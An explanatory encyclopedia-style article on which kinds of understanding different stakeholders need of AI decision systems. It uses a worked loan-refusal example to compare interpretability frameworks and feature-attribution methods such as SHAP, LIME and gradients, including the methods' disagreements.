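# The kinds of understanding that different people need of AI systems, and how they conflict

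## What it means for an AI system to be understandable, and to whom

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), intelligibility is the degree to which a given person can understand a given aspect of a system well enough for a given purpose. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use AI systems to make or inform decisions about people. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer works out rules from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The resulting model turns inputs, such as a person's income, into an output, such as a risk score, sometimes through millions of intermediate numbers. Engineers, auditors, front-line staff, the people affected by the decisions and the voters whose laws permit the system's use may all want to understand it, but they want different kinds of understanding.

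The problem is older than machine learning. In the late 1970s and 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" out of explicit symbolic rules, and these could print a full trace of their reasoning. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) recounts that developers found the traces hard to read, and that doctors and geologists could make little of them because the steps did not resemble their own thinking. Even computer scientists still struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs, Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The terminology adds some confusion. A UK parliamentary committee found that its expert witnesses spoke of transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably, and it chose "intelligibility" for the broader issue.

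### An incomplete question

The question "Is this model interpretable?" is incomplete because the answer depends on who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand about it, and for what purpose.

Whether an AI system is understandable depends on who is trying to understand it. Logistic regression, for example, is a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) counts it among the interpretable models because somebody versed in machine learning can follow it, but holds that formulas and numerical weights are of no use to a consumer whom a bank has turned down. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, concluded that researchers should ask to whom a system is interpretable rather than whether it is interpretable.

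It matters just as much which aspect of a system a person understands. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, by Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of the models consisted of human-readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk. The researchers could read this rule but couldn't explain it until they thought about where the data came from. Hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received excellent treatment and tended to recover. Someone who understood the model perfectly but knew nothing about the data would have had reason to treat asthmatics as low-risk patients.

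What makes a model understandable can depend on what people need to do with it. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe an experiment they ran with colleagues, in which laypeople recruited online predicted apartment prices with a model's help. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw it either as a black box or as a linear formula with its weights displayed. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But seeing the formula made participants worse at noticing and correcting for the model's sizable mistakes, probably because they had too much to take in.

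In *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) use this dependence on purpose to dispute a familiar argument that intelligibility is a luxury. According to that argument, intelligible models are a subset of all models, and the best model in a subset can at most equal the best model overall, so requiring intelligibility will usually reduce accuracy. Zhou and Danks reply that accuracy and intelligibility are valuable only to the extent that they help people reach their goals, and that accuracy is only one goal among many. The mathematical step in the argument still holds, but only for a fixed subset, and which models belong in the subset depends on who has to understand them and why. The loss of accuracy may also be small. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach point to evidence that simple models perform nearly as well as complex ones on many tasks, including some in criminal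 justice and healthcare.

Formal work on interpretability also has to specify who a model is interpretable to. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which aims to derive interpretable methods from mathematical first principles, starts from an entity that wants to do something with a model, such as simulate its output, verify its decisions or find the cause of a failure. The model counts as interpretable for that entity if each concept has the same meaning for the entity as in the model, the concepts together determine the output, and the model combines them only in ways the entity can reason about. In the more practical *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask their fellow researchers to name the audience for each piece of work and the decisions it should support.

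Zhou and Danks separate whether a system seems intelligible to someone from whether that person has the understanding their goals require. This keeps a definition relative to persons from reducing intelligibility to a feeling. A system can seem intelligible to people who lack the understanding they need. When Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and colleagues watched data scientists use two popular explanation tools, the participants were enthusiastic and often over-trusted the tools, but few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

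### Six roles around a system

Tomsett and colleagues, who worked at IBM Research and Cardiff University, identify six roles that people can have in relation to an AI system. One of their examples is a loan application. The *creators* are the people who built the system and the owners of its intellectual property, whether at the lender or an outside developer. *Operators* enter the data and receive the output, which in a bank is the job of customer-facing staff. *Executors* make the decision that the output informs. In this example they are more senior employees, because they set the business rules and the customer-facing staff only pass on the result. The applicant is the *decision-subject*. *Data-subjects* are earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the model, and they may not know this. *Examiners*, such as a regulator's staff or a financial ombudsman, are involved only when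 somebody audits or investigates the system.

The roles matter because people in each have different goals. Creators want to understand a system so they can improve it. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused, perhaps to challenge the refusal or to do better next time. Data-subjects may care what happens if they withdraw their data, which depends on the type of model. A method that compares each new case with stored records changes at once, whereas a neural network doesn't change until someone retrains it. An examiner reviewing last year's decisions needs the system to respond as it did then, which is expensive if the model updates continuously.

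One person can fill several of these roles at once. Somebody planning a drive with a phone app is operator, executor and decision-subject. The roles can also be hard to assign, and Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves over whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a treatment. Zhou and Danks prefer to sort people by their goals, so anyone who wants to know a system's inner workings counts as an "Engineer" whatever their job. The six roles also leave out some people, such as a voter who has never applied for a loan and whose data no lender holds, but who still has a stake in the rules on lending. Zhou and Danks come closer to including this voter when they allow that a large enough deployment may affect the whole public.

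### Explanation, justification and documentation

These people may receive an explanation, a justification or a document, and it is easy to give them one when they need another.

An explanation is an account of how or why something happened, given to a recipient. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish it from an interpretation, their term for the understanding the recipient forms. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying methods of explaining AI, makes a similar distinction between "sense-giving" and "sense-reading", and adds that the first does not guarantee the second. For example, a loan applicant may still not understand a decision after the lender has explained it accurately.

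A justification explains why a decision or rule is right or acceptable. According to Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, it need not describe the process that led to the decision. In Górski's example, intuition and personal bias may influence a judge, but the written judgment gives reasons drawn from the law, and nobody expects it to report which neurons fired. Górski objects that technical tools show bank customers something about the system's internal workings, when they need something like a written judgment, with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them.

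Definitions of justification differ in how closely a justification must follow the real causes of a decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a study of reason-giving in law, treats an explanation as one part of a justification, so anyone defending a refusal must also give the main factors behind it. Miller's definition is looser, which carries a risk. Suppose a clerk mistypes an applicant's income and the system refuses the loan for that reason. A lender free to offer any good reason could defend the refusal by citing the applicant's late payments, even though the clerk's mistake caused it.

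Writers also disagree about what needs justifying. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve "justification" for the use of a model as a whole, across everyone it might be used on. It has an epistemic part, whether the model is reliable, and a moral part, which includes whether its use is fair and legitimate. They argue that an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail the moral test too. They acknowledge an opposing view, that a justification has to give the reasons for the particular decision. Both usages are helpful, since an applicant can ask why a particular refusal is right and a legislator can ask why the lending rule is. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, report a narrower usage, in which a justification explains why one should believe that a prediction is correct. That would not fully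 answer the applicant, because a lender could correctly predict that someone will default and still have relied on information it should not have used.

Documentation is the set of records about a system that exist before anyone asks about a particular case. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why and how someone collected it and what uses it suits. A model card briefly describes how a model performs and the value judgements that went into its design and testing. Such records can help answer questions that cannot be settled by inspecting the model. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of question, about how a system works, how its makers designed, tested and governed it, and what records an investigator would need. The records have to be in place early, because nobody can reconstruct an explanation after the event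 without the right data. Their usefulness also depends on the reader. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach suggest that a customer deciding whether to buy a system may get less from detailed datasheets than from a plain summary of what the system can and cannot do.

### Three sources of opacity

An AI system is opaque when people cannot understand it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state hides its methods to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is a lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code or statistical formulas even when given them. The third is machine learning itself, because a model can have so many inputs, and combine them in such complex ways, that even an expert with full access may not be able to follow how it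 works.

Each source calls for a different remedy. Disclosure helps against secrecy but not against a reader's lack of training. Górski argues that even if lenders gave applicants the source code, weights and training data, the applicants would still lack knowledge they could act on. Teaching or plain language helps readers who lack training. Neither disclosure nor teaching makes a very large network simple, so engineers must either build a smaller model or accept an approximate account of the one they have.

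### A refused loan and six questions about it

An invented case shows how much can stay unclear when these obstacles are nearly gone. A lender uses logistic regression with three inputs and publishes the whole formula. For each applicant it computes

z = 1.0 + 0.8·I − 2.0·D − 0.5·L

where I is monthly income in thousands of euros, D is the share of that income going to debt, and L is the number of recent late payments. The number z is the log-odds of repayment, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. To turn z back into a probability p, the lender computes p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). It approves the loan when p is at least 0.80, which is the same as requiring a z of at least 1.386.

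The applicant earns 2,500 euros a month, spends 60 per cent of it on debt and has three recent late payments, so I = 2.5, D = 0.6 and L = 3. Then z = 1.0 + 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.3, which gives a repayment probability of 0.574, or odds of about 1.35 to 1. The lender requires odds of 4 to 1, so it refuses the loan.

Six people now ask about the refusal, and each question calls for a different kind of understanding.

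| Kind of understanding | Question about the refusal | What the understanding consists in |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | An engineer: how did these inputs lead to a refusal? | A grasp of the internal process by which a system turns inputs into outputs |
| Statistical | An auditor: how many applicants with this score do repay, and does the model misjudge some groups more than others? | A grasp of how a system performs over many cases, including how often, for whom and how badly it errs |
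| Institutional | An ombudsman's investigator: who chose the 0.80 threshold, and who answers for it? | A grasp of who built, approved, runs and answers for a system, and under which rules |
| Practical | A loan officer: should I let the refusal stand or override it? | Knowing what to do with a system or its output, such as when to rely on it, override it or change one's own situation |
| Ethical | The applicant: is it right to refuse me on these grounds? | A grasp of the reasons that would justify a system's decision or its use |
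| Democratic | A voter: should the law let lenders decide in this way? | What citizens collectively need to grasp in order to authorise, criticise and change the use of a system |

No published standard lists exactly these six kinds, which organize distinctions that existing frameworks divide differently. Each kind corresponds to a type of question, and one person may ask several types. The applicant, for example, will probably also ask what to change before applying again, which is a practical question.

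The engineer can read the answer off the formula. High debt lowered the score by 1.2 and the late payments lowered it by 1.5, leaving it 1.086 below the threshold. The formula is much less useful to the auditor, who needs a record of outcomes to check whether a prediction of 0.574 means that about 57 in every 100 such applicants repay. The formula doesn't show the investigator who chose the 0.80 cutoff or whether anyone at the lender has the authority to make an exception.

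The loan officer is somewhat better off, and can see that this was not a near miss. But L = 3 is the same whether the applicant neglected three bills or a bank error delayed three payments, and that difference may decide whether an override makes sense. The applicant can use the formula to work out which combinations of income, debt and late payments would pass. But the applicant asked whether the refusal is right, and the weight of −0.5 shows how heavily the lender counts a late payment, but not why it should count that much. The voter's question is also about how widely other lenders use such scores, what they would do instead, and which public body could change the rules.

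## How published frameworks divide the kinds of understanding

The six questions about the refused loan could also be grouped by what each person wants to achieve, by the form of the question, or by the information that would answer it. Published frameworks sort different things, so their categories do not exactly match each other or the six kinds.

### Goals and questions

Zhou and Danks sort people by their goals. Engineers want to build or change a system, Users work with it directly to get something done, and Affectees do neither but are helped or hindered by its outputs. The understanding each group needs depends largely on what its members can do.

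An Affectee can change at most the inputs to a system. A loan applicant, for example, can pay off debts but cannot rewrite the lender's model. Affectees therefore need *difference-making* understanding, which means knowing how different inputs would have changed the output. With no late payments, the applicant's score would have been 1.8 instead of 0.3, and the lender would have approved the loan. The applicant can know this without knowing how the computer calculates the score. Similarly, in Zhou and Danks's example, someone can know the value of x² − y² for any x and y without knowing whether a machine squares the two numbers and subtracts, or multiplies their sum by their difference. Test queries can therefore give people difference-making understanding even of a large neural network. However, the differences they learn about may hold only inside the system. Changing a symptom in the input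 may change an AI system's diagnosis, but suppressing the symptom will not cure the patient.

Users need *function-based* understanding, which means knowing what the system is for, what its outputs mean and under what conditions it works acceptably. Zhou and Danks argue that this supports sturdier trust than a good track record does, because someone who knows only the track record cannot tell whether a new case falls within the normal range. Engineers need *causal-process* understanding, which covers the architecture, parameters, internal states and training, so that they can make targeted changes. In 2020 Zhou and Danks thought deep neural networks almost never allowed this.

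Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts kinds of understanding by the questions people ask about a system. The scheme comes from David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which cognitive scientists can analyse a system such as human vision. At the computational level they ask *what* the system does and *why*, at the algorithmic level *how* it does it, and at the implementational level *where* in its physical parts it does it.

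Zednik matches these questions to the roles that Tomsett and colleagues identified, using their loan example. A bank teller asks what the system does, because the teller must enter a date of birth in the right format and know which output to pass on. A back-office employee who receives the value 0.794 has to interpret it as a high risk, and Zednik counts this as a why-question because it connects the number to something outside the computer. An examiner asks why to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Applicants and past borrowers also ask why, while creators ask how and where. Zednik allows for exceptions, such as an applicant who wants to know where in the world a lender stores personal data, since the law differs between countries.

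Answering a why-question here means identifying the regularity in the world that the system has picked up. Zednik recalls a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks showed sunny weather and all those of enemy tanks showed clouds, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. A picture highlighting the clouds would answer the why-question. For many people, then, making a system transparent means examining its environment more than its internal workings. Such an answer is not a justification, because it doesn't establish whether anyone may act on the regularity.

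Much of the apparent disagreement between the two frameworks about who needs to know how inputs map to outputs is a difference in terminology. Zhou and Danks assign this knowledge to the people affected, and Zednik assigns it to operators. But Zednik also wants applicants to learn that a low income can lead to a refusal, which Zhou and Danks would call difference-making understanding. Zednik thinks applicants don't need to know how the system represents income and calculates with it.

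### What an organisation should tell people

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* as practical advice for any organisation that uses AI to make or support decisions about individuals. One part of it, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, sorts explanations into six types by their content.

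A *rationale* explanation gives the reasons for a decision in accessible language. A *responsibility* explanation covers who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review. A *data* explanation covers the data used in a particular decision and to train and test the model. A *fairness* explanation covers the steps taken against bias and whether the individual was treated equitably. A *safety and performance* explanation covers accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. An *impact* explanation describes how the system and its decisions may affect the individual and society.

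The ICO also divides each type into process-based explanations, which show that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, and outcome-based explanations, which clarify a particular decision. To explain fairness, a lender could describe how it tested its model for bias (process), and could also tell an applicant whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity would have received the same decision (outcome).

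This division works better for some types than for others. The ICO concedes that responsibility is, strictly, all process, but adds that people need to know how to request a review after a decision. Performance is harder to divide because an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual. It can then only give assurance that the system ran properly and report how well it did in tests. The refused applicant could learn from test results what share of people with a score of 0.3 repay their loans, but not whether he or she would have repaid.

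The guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. By July 2026 the ICO had replaced the review notice on its page on the six types with one saying that the Act's data protection provisions were in force. *AdTech 3.0*, published by the ICO in November 2026, still described the ICO's new guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming.

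### Knowledge, needs and reasons

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) describe people's knowledge separately from their needs, and argue that sorting people by role confuses the two. An auditor may want the same detail about individual inputs as a developer but lack a developer's training. A doctor and a patient may both make decisions based on a diagnostic system but need different explanations because they differ in medical knowledge.

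"Beyond Expertise and Roles" (Suresh et al., 2021) divides knowledge into formal knowledge, such as textbook theory; instrumental knowledge, which is skill in applying theory and using tools; and personal knowledge, which comes from experience and includes values. Each type can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data or the wider social setting. In the paper's loan example, a complete explanation would cover the model, its training data and how that data came to look as it does, for instance through redlining, the American practice of denying loans to people in certain, often Black, neighbourhoods.

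Needs come at three levels. Two long-term goals, understanding and trust, lie behind seven shorter-term objectives:

- debugging or improving a model
- complying with standards or regulations
- deciding how to act on an output
- justifying actions that an output influenced
- finding out how one's own data is being used
- learning about a domain
- contesting a decision

The next level down has five tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination, for instance, can help an applicant contest a refusal and help a loan officer decide how much weight to give the model's output. Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers with this vocabulary and found that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them. This is good evidence that the vocabulary covers what researchers had been writing about, but weaker evidence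 that it covers everyone with a stake in a system.

In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) start from the more recent problem of why anyone should still want to understand results if an AI system produces and checks them more reliably than people could. They were responding in part to OpenAI's release of a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, after which the Association for Human Mathematics called for a science centred on human understanding.

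One framework gives four rationales for understanding. *Reflective agency* is using understanding to decide what to pursue, as when someone compares career paths and changes their goals. *Effective action* is using it to reach a goal already accepted, as when an engineer works out why an AI-generated program fails. *Collective governance* requires people to understand who has authority to decide, how decision-makers handle trade-offs and who is accountable. *Epistemic value* is the value of understanding for its own sake, as when someone studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity.

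Zhu and colleagues separate the rationale for understanding from who understands and what is understood. An individual may seek understanding to hold an institution to account, and a scientific community may seek it out of curiosity. The thing understood need not be an AI system, since someone can understand a proof without understanding the model that wrote it. The researchers drew the four rationales from a selective reading of the literature and their own project experience, and tried them out only on two hypothetical cases. They describe the list as extensible.

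### Where the frameworks fit the six kinds

The table places each framework's categories beside the kind of understanding they come closest to, so the matches are approximate.

| Kind of understanding | Zhou and Danks | Zednik | ICO | Suresh and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Causal-process | How; where | Rationale, in part | Debug or improve the model | Effective action |
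| Statistical | Function-based, in part | Why, in part | Safety and performance; fairness; data | Know the model's strengths and limitations | Effective action |
| Institutional | None | Where, for legal jurisdiction only | Responsibility | Comply with standards or regulations | Collective governance |
| Practical | Difference-making; function-based | What; why | Rationale; impact | Decide how to act on an output | Effective action; reflective agency |
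| Ethical | None | None | Fairness; rationale, in part | Justify actions; contest a decision | Collective governance, in part |
| Democratic | None | None | Impact, in part | None | Collective governance |

Some categories are too broad to fit in one row. The category of effective action covers the engineer tracing a fault, the auditor counting errors and the loan officer considering an override, though each needs different information. The ICO expects a rationale explanation to help people both challenge a decision and change their behaviour for next time. An explanation can serve one of these uses without the other, because an applicant who knows exactly what to change before reapplying may still not know whether the refusal was right.

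Other categories have no row in the table. Suresh and colleagues list learning about a domain as an objective, but this is more about the domain, such as surgery or lending, than about the system. The same is often true of epistemic value. An interest in how one's own data is used fits no single row, because a full answer would cover which inputs the model takes, who holds them and under what rules.

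Zhou and Danks have no category for who is responsible for a system or for what voters need to know, because they assume that Affectees cannot change the broader social and technical system around a model "without substantial effort" and so can work only with its inputs. This is a fair description of one applicant dealing with one lender, but citizens acting together can change lending law. If the understanding people need depends on what they can change, these citizens need a kind that Zhou and Danks do not describe. The framework could include it, since Zhou and Danks say it can be extended to groups with other goals.

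Zednik's scheme also does little to help the ombudsman's investigator find out who chose the 0.80 threshold. Marr's levels concern what a system does and how, and the person who chose the threshold is not part of the system in that sense.

The ICO covers responsibility, but it names staff, affected individuals and auditors as the audiences for explanations. It hopes that an impact explanation will make people more confident and active in debates about AI, but still treats them as recipients of information from an organisation that has already decided to use the system, or is about to. Suresh and colleagues come a little closer to covering the voter, since they want the general public to be able to give feedback and activists to be able to contest decisions. But their seven objectives don't include deciding whether anyone should use a system at all. Zhu and colleagues cover that decision under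 collective governance, but they don't separately cover the reasons that would justify a single refusal.

### The argument for more than one kind

Zhou and Danks give the clearest argument that people need several kinds of understanding. Its steps are easier to examine when set out in full:

1. People value understanding an AI system for the goals it helps them to reach.
2. Those goals differ in kind.
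3. No single kind of understanding serves goals that differ in kind.
4. People therefore need different kinds of understanding.

Zhou and Danks argue that understanding matters because of people's goals. Someone who could achieve all their goals with a black box, they say, would have no clear reason to demand a change in the system. Speith, Baum and colleagues (2021) offer some support: according to earlier research they cite, a main aim of methods for explaining AI is to satisfy stakeholders' interests, expectations and demands.

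Epistemic value challenges this premise, because if some people want to understand a proof for its own sake, understanding is not always a means to something else. It would be better to weaken the premise to say that people *often* value understanding for the goals it serves than to count satisfying curiosity as a goal. Anything a person wants would then count, which would make the premise almost empty. The conclusion still holds under the weaker premise, because understanding sought for its own sake would add to the variety of needs.

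The claim that goals differ in kind is easy to accept in the loan case, where the engineer wants to improve the model, the investigator wants to hold someone responsible, and the voter wants to decide what the rules should be.

Zhou and Danks infer from people's different goals that they need different kinds of understanding, but this inference needs a further premise, because different goals can sometimes call for the same knowledge. A tourist and a delivery driver can use the same street map, and Suresh and colleagues found tasks that served several objectives at once. To show that two people need different kinds of understanding, it helps to ask whether someone could have everything one of them needs and still lack what the other needs. The loan case meets this test, because the engineer can account for every part of the score without knowing how many such applicants repay, and the auditor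 could learn the repayment rate from past records without seeing the formula.

### Objections to the argument

Perhaps there is only one notion of understanding, with adjustable settings for things like background knowledge and level of detail. Intelligibility may seem to be such a notion, since it is relative to a person, an aspect and a purpose. Zhou and Danks reject the idea because they think the variety of goals makes the notions qualitatively different. Yet they also write that going from Affectees to Users to Engineers is largely a matter of adding information, which seems more like adjusting a setting.

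Such a dial can adjust the depth of someone's understanding, but not its kind. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), distinguishes *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, from *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. One example in the paper is a short program that prints a song counting down from 99 bottles. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, and someone with deep comprehension may notice that it will wrongly print "1 bottles" near the end. Someone with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, and someone with deep enabledness can restructure the program to remove the mistake. Knowing about the mistake and being able to fix it are therefore different kinds of understanding, though complex actions usually require some comprehension.

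The objection is right that one general definition can cover every case, but that does not mean a lender can meet every need by giving more or less of the same information. The lender in the loan case has published its whole formula and has no more detail about the calculation to give, yet most questions about the refusal remain open.

A different objection is that people do not stay in one role. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) reports that interviews Hoffman and colleagues held with a range of stakeholders cast doubt on the assumption that stakeholders fall into clearly distinct groups. People took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles they did not hold. *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (Hoffman, Klein and colleagues, 2021) calls the concept of a stakeholder misleading because the interviewees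 had several roles at once. It recommends speaking of roles instead of putting each person into a single category.

This is a serious problem for anyone who would assign explanations by job title. It is a much smaller problem for the argument that there are several kinds of understanding, because that argument is about needs, and one person can have several. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) themselves conclude in *Explainable AI* that individuals often serve in several roles and so can have different immediate goals. For example, a loan officer who is refused a mortgage by another bank still knows how to use a score at work, but now also wants to know whether the refusal was fair. Zhou and Danks allow for such cases, though they suspect that people mostly switch quickly between sets of goals and seldom hold them all at once. The interviews give some reason to doubt this, but the argument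 does not depend on whether they are right.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan accepts that interpretability matters only as a means, but recommends aiming directly at the ends it is meant to serve. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises Krishnan's argument that "interpretable" and similar terms are too unclear to serve as requirements for AI. They leave open whether people should understand a prediction, the workings that produced it or the reasons that would justify it, and knowing the workings would not supply the reasons. Krishnan argues that people really want AI to be ethical and trustworthy, and that there may be other ways to achieve this, but does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

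Dividing understanding into kinds partly answers the complaint about unclear terms, because it helps replace a vague demand like "make the model interpretable" with a specific one like "show how often the model wrongly refuses applicants over 60". The division also includes Krishnan's distinction between causes and reasons, since tracing a calculation belongs to technical understanding and judging the reasons for a decision belongs to ethical understanding.

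Krishnan's recommendation to aim at the ends directly is harder to answer, and in some cases it is right. A regulator that wants to know whether a lender refuses some groups more often than others can compare outcomes without looking inside the model. But the recommendation still leads to a kind of understanding here, because the regulator learns how the system performs across groups instead of how the model works inside.

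Some purposes also depend on the affected person's own understanding. The ICO points out that people can argue more coherently against a decision if they know the reasoning behind it. A representative could make that argument for them, and Zednik suggests that society may sometimes have to rely on expert witnesses to protect people who cannot master the relevant facts. But the representative or expert then needs to understand the decision, and the affected person needs to know enough to realise that there may be something to challenge.

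## Technical understanding: how the system produces its outputs

Someone with technical understanding of a system knows how it produces its outputs well enough to predict the effects of internal changes and to find and repair faults.

In the loan case, the engineer can easily predict the effect of a change and find the cause of a fault. If the lender halved the weight on late payments from −0.5 to −0.25, the engineer could work out in advance that the refused applicant's score would rise from 0.3 to 1.05, still below the 1.386 needed for approval. If a software update began sending the debt share to the model as 60 instead of 0.6, the debt term would fall from −1.2 to −120, and the lender would refuse nearly everyone with any debt. An engineer who knows that the formula expects a fraction could trace the refusals to that term and correct the units.

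Most of the other people involved don't need technical understanding themselves. The applicant cannot edit the model, the loan officer only has to know when to distrust it, and the auditor can count wrong refusals without examining how it works. But they depend on someone having that understanding. If the faulty update caused the refusal, the applicant needs an engineer to find the fault. An outside investigator may also need technical understanding when there is reason to doubt the lender's account of what went wrong.

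### Dividing a score among its inputs

Engineers often begin with an *attribution*, which divides one output among the inputs that contributed to it, relative to a chosen point of comparison. In a linear model whose inputs are independent of one another, the calculation is short:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, spends 30 per cent of it on debt and has 0.5 recent late payments. That gives a score of 2.55, well above the threshold.

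| Input | Weight | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, thousands of euros | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.40 |
| Share of income going to debt | −2.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.60 |
| Recent late payments | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| Total | | | | −2.25 |

The contributions add up to the whole fall from 2.55 to 0.3, and late payments account for more than half of it. Debt lowered the score by 1.2 and late payments lowered it by 1.5 when the comparison was with someone who had neither, so an attribution means little unless the reader knows what comparison it is based on.

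The condition that inputs be independent matters because attributing an output to an input requires estimating what the model would have produced without that input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes two common ways to do this. The first replaces the input with values from the comparison group, regardless of the applicant's other details. The second replaces it with values that those details make likely. The two agree only when the inputs are independent. If low earners tend to carry more debt, the second method shifts some of the credit between income and debt. It can also credit an input that the formula ignores, such as a postcode, because that input is correlated with income. The first method reflects only what the formula does, but it can involve testing the model on combinations of income and debt that no real applicant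 has.

### Why a neural network is harder

The simple formula fails for nonlinear models. It fails even for the lender's model if one attributes the probability of repayment instead of the score. The average applicant has a repayment probability of 92.8 per cent and the refused applicant one of 57.4 per cent. Changing only the average applicant's late payments to match the refused applicant's lowers the probability by 14 percentage points. If one changes income and debt first, the same change in late payments lowers it by 25 points, and neither order is more correct.

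One solution is the *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Here, it is an input's average effect over every possible order of the inputs. With three inputs there are six orders, and the averages are 19.6 points for late payments, 9.4 for debt and 6.3 for income. Apart from rounding, these add up to the whole fall.

In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others at every stage of the calculation. Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs. Three inputs have 8 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Popular methods therefore take shortcuts. SHAP usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the network and fits a small linear formula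 to the results. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input.

The network is also harder to repair than the loan formula. An engineer who thinks that late payments count for too much in the formula can change one weight. An attribution for the network might also rank late payments first, but it would not show which of the network's millions of parameters to change.

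### When attribution methods disagree

Different methods can give conflicting attributions even for the loan formula, where nothing is hidden. The table applies three such methods to the refused applicant's score.

| Method | Income | Debt | Late payments | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × distance from average | −0.40 | −0.60 | −1.25 | Late payments |
| Gradient (the weight alone) | +0.80 | −2.00 | −0.50 | Debt |
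| Gradient × input (weight × applicant's value) | +2.00 | −1.20 | −1.50 | Income |

Each method ranks a different input first, and the methods differ on whether income counted for or against the applicant. The arithmetic is correct in each case. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit of each input, so its ranking depends on the units, and debt would rank last if the lender recorded it in percentage points. Gradient × input compares the applicant with someone whose inputs are all zero.

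With a formula this short, an engineer can see why the results differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people cannot. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees minded when the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

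The researchers turned these complaints into six measures of agreement and applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network with seven inputs, trained on criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and stronger still for a network that sorted news stories by topic, where in most cases two methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, or practically no agreement.

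In the last part of the study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Some chose a method for its theory or because it was newer, and others because its explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when looking for faults, because a faulty model may well have a strange explanation. One participant did treat an odd result as a warning, saying that a method that gave weight only to age and race might point to bias in the data.

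The study's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of practitioners either resolved such conflicts with arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements at work. The evidence that the methods conflict, which comes from measurements on models and data, is much stronger than the survey evidence on how practitioners handle those conflicts.

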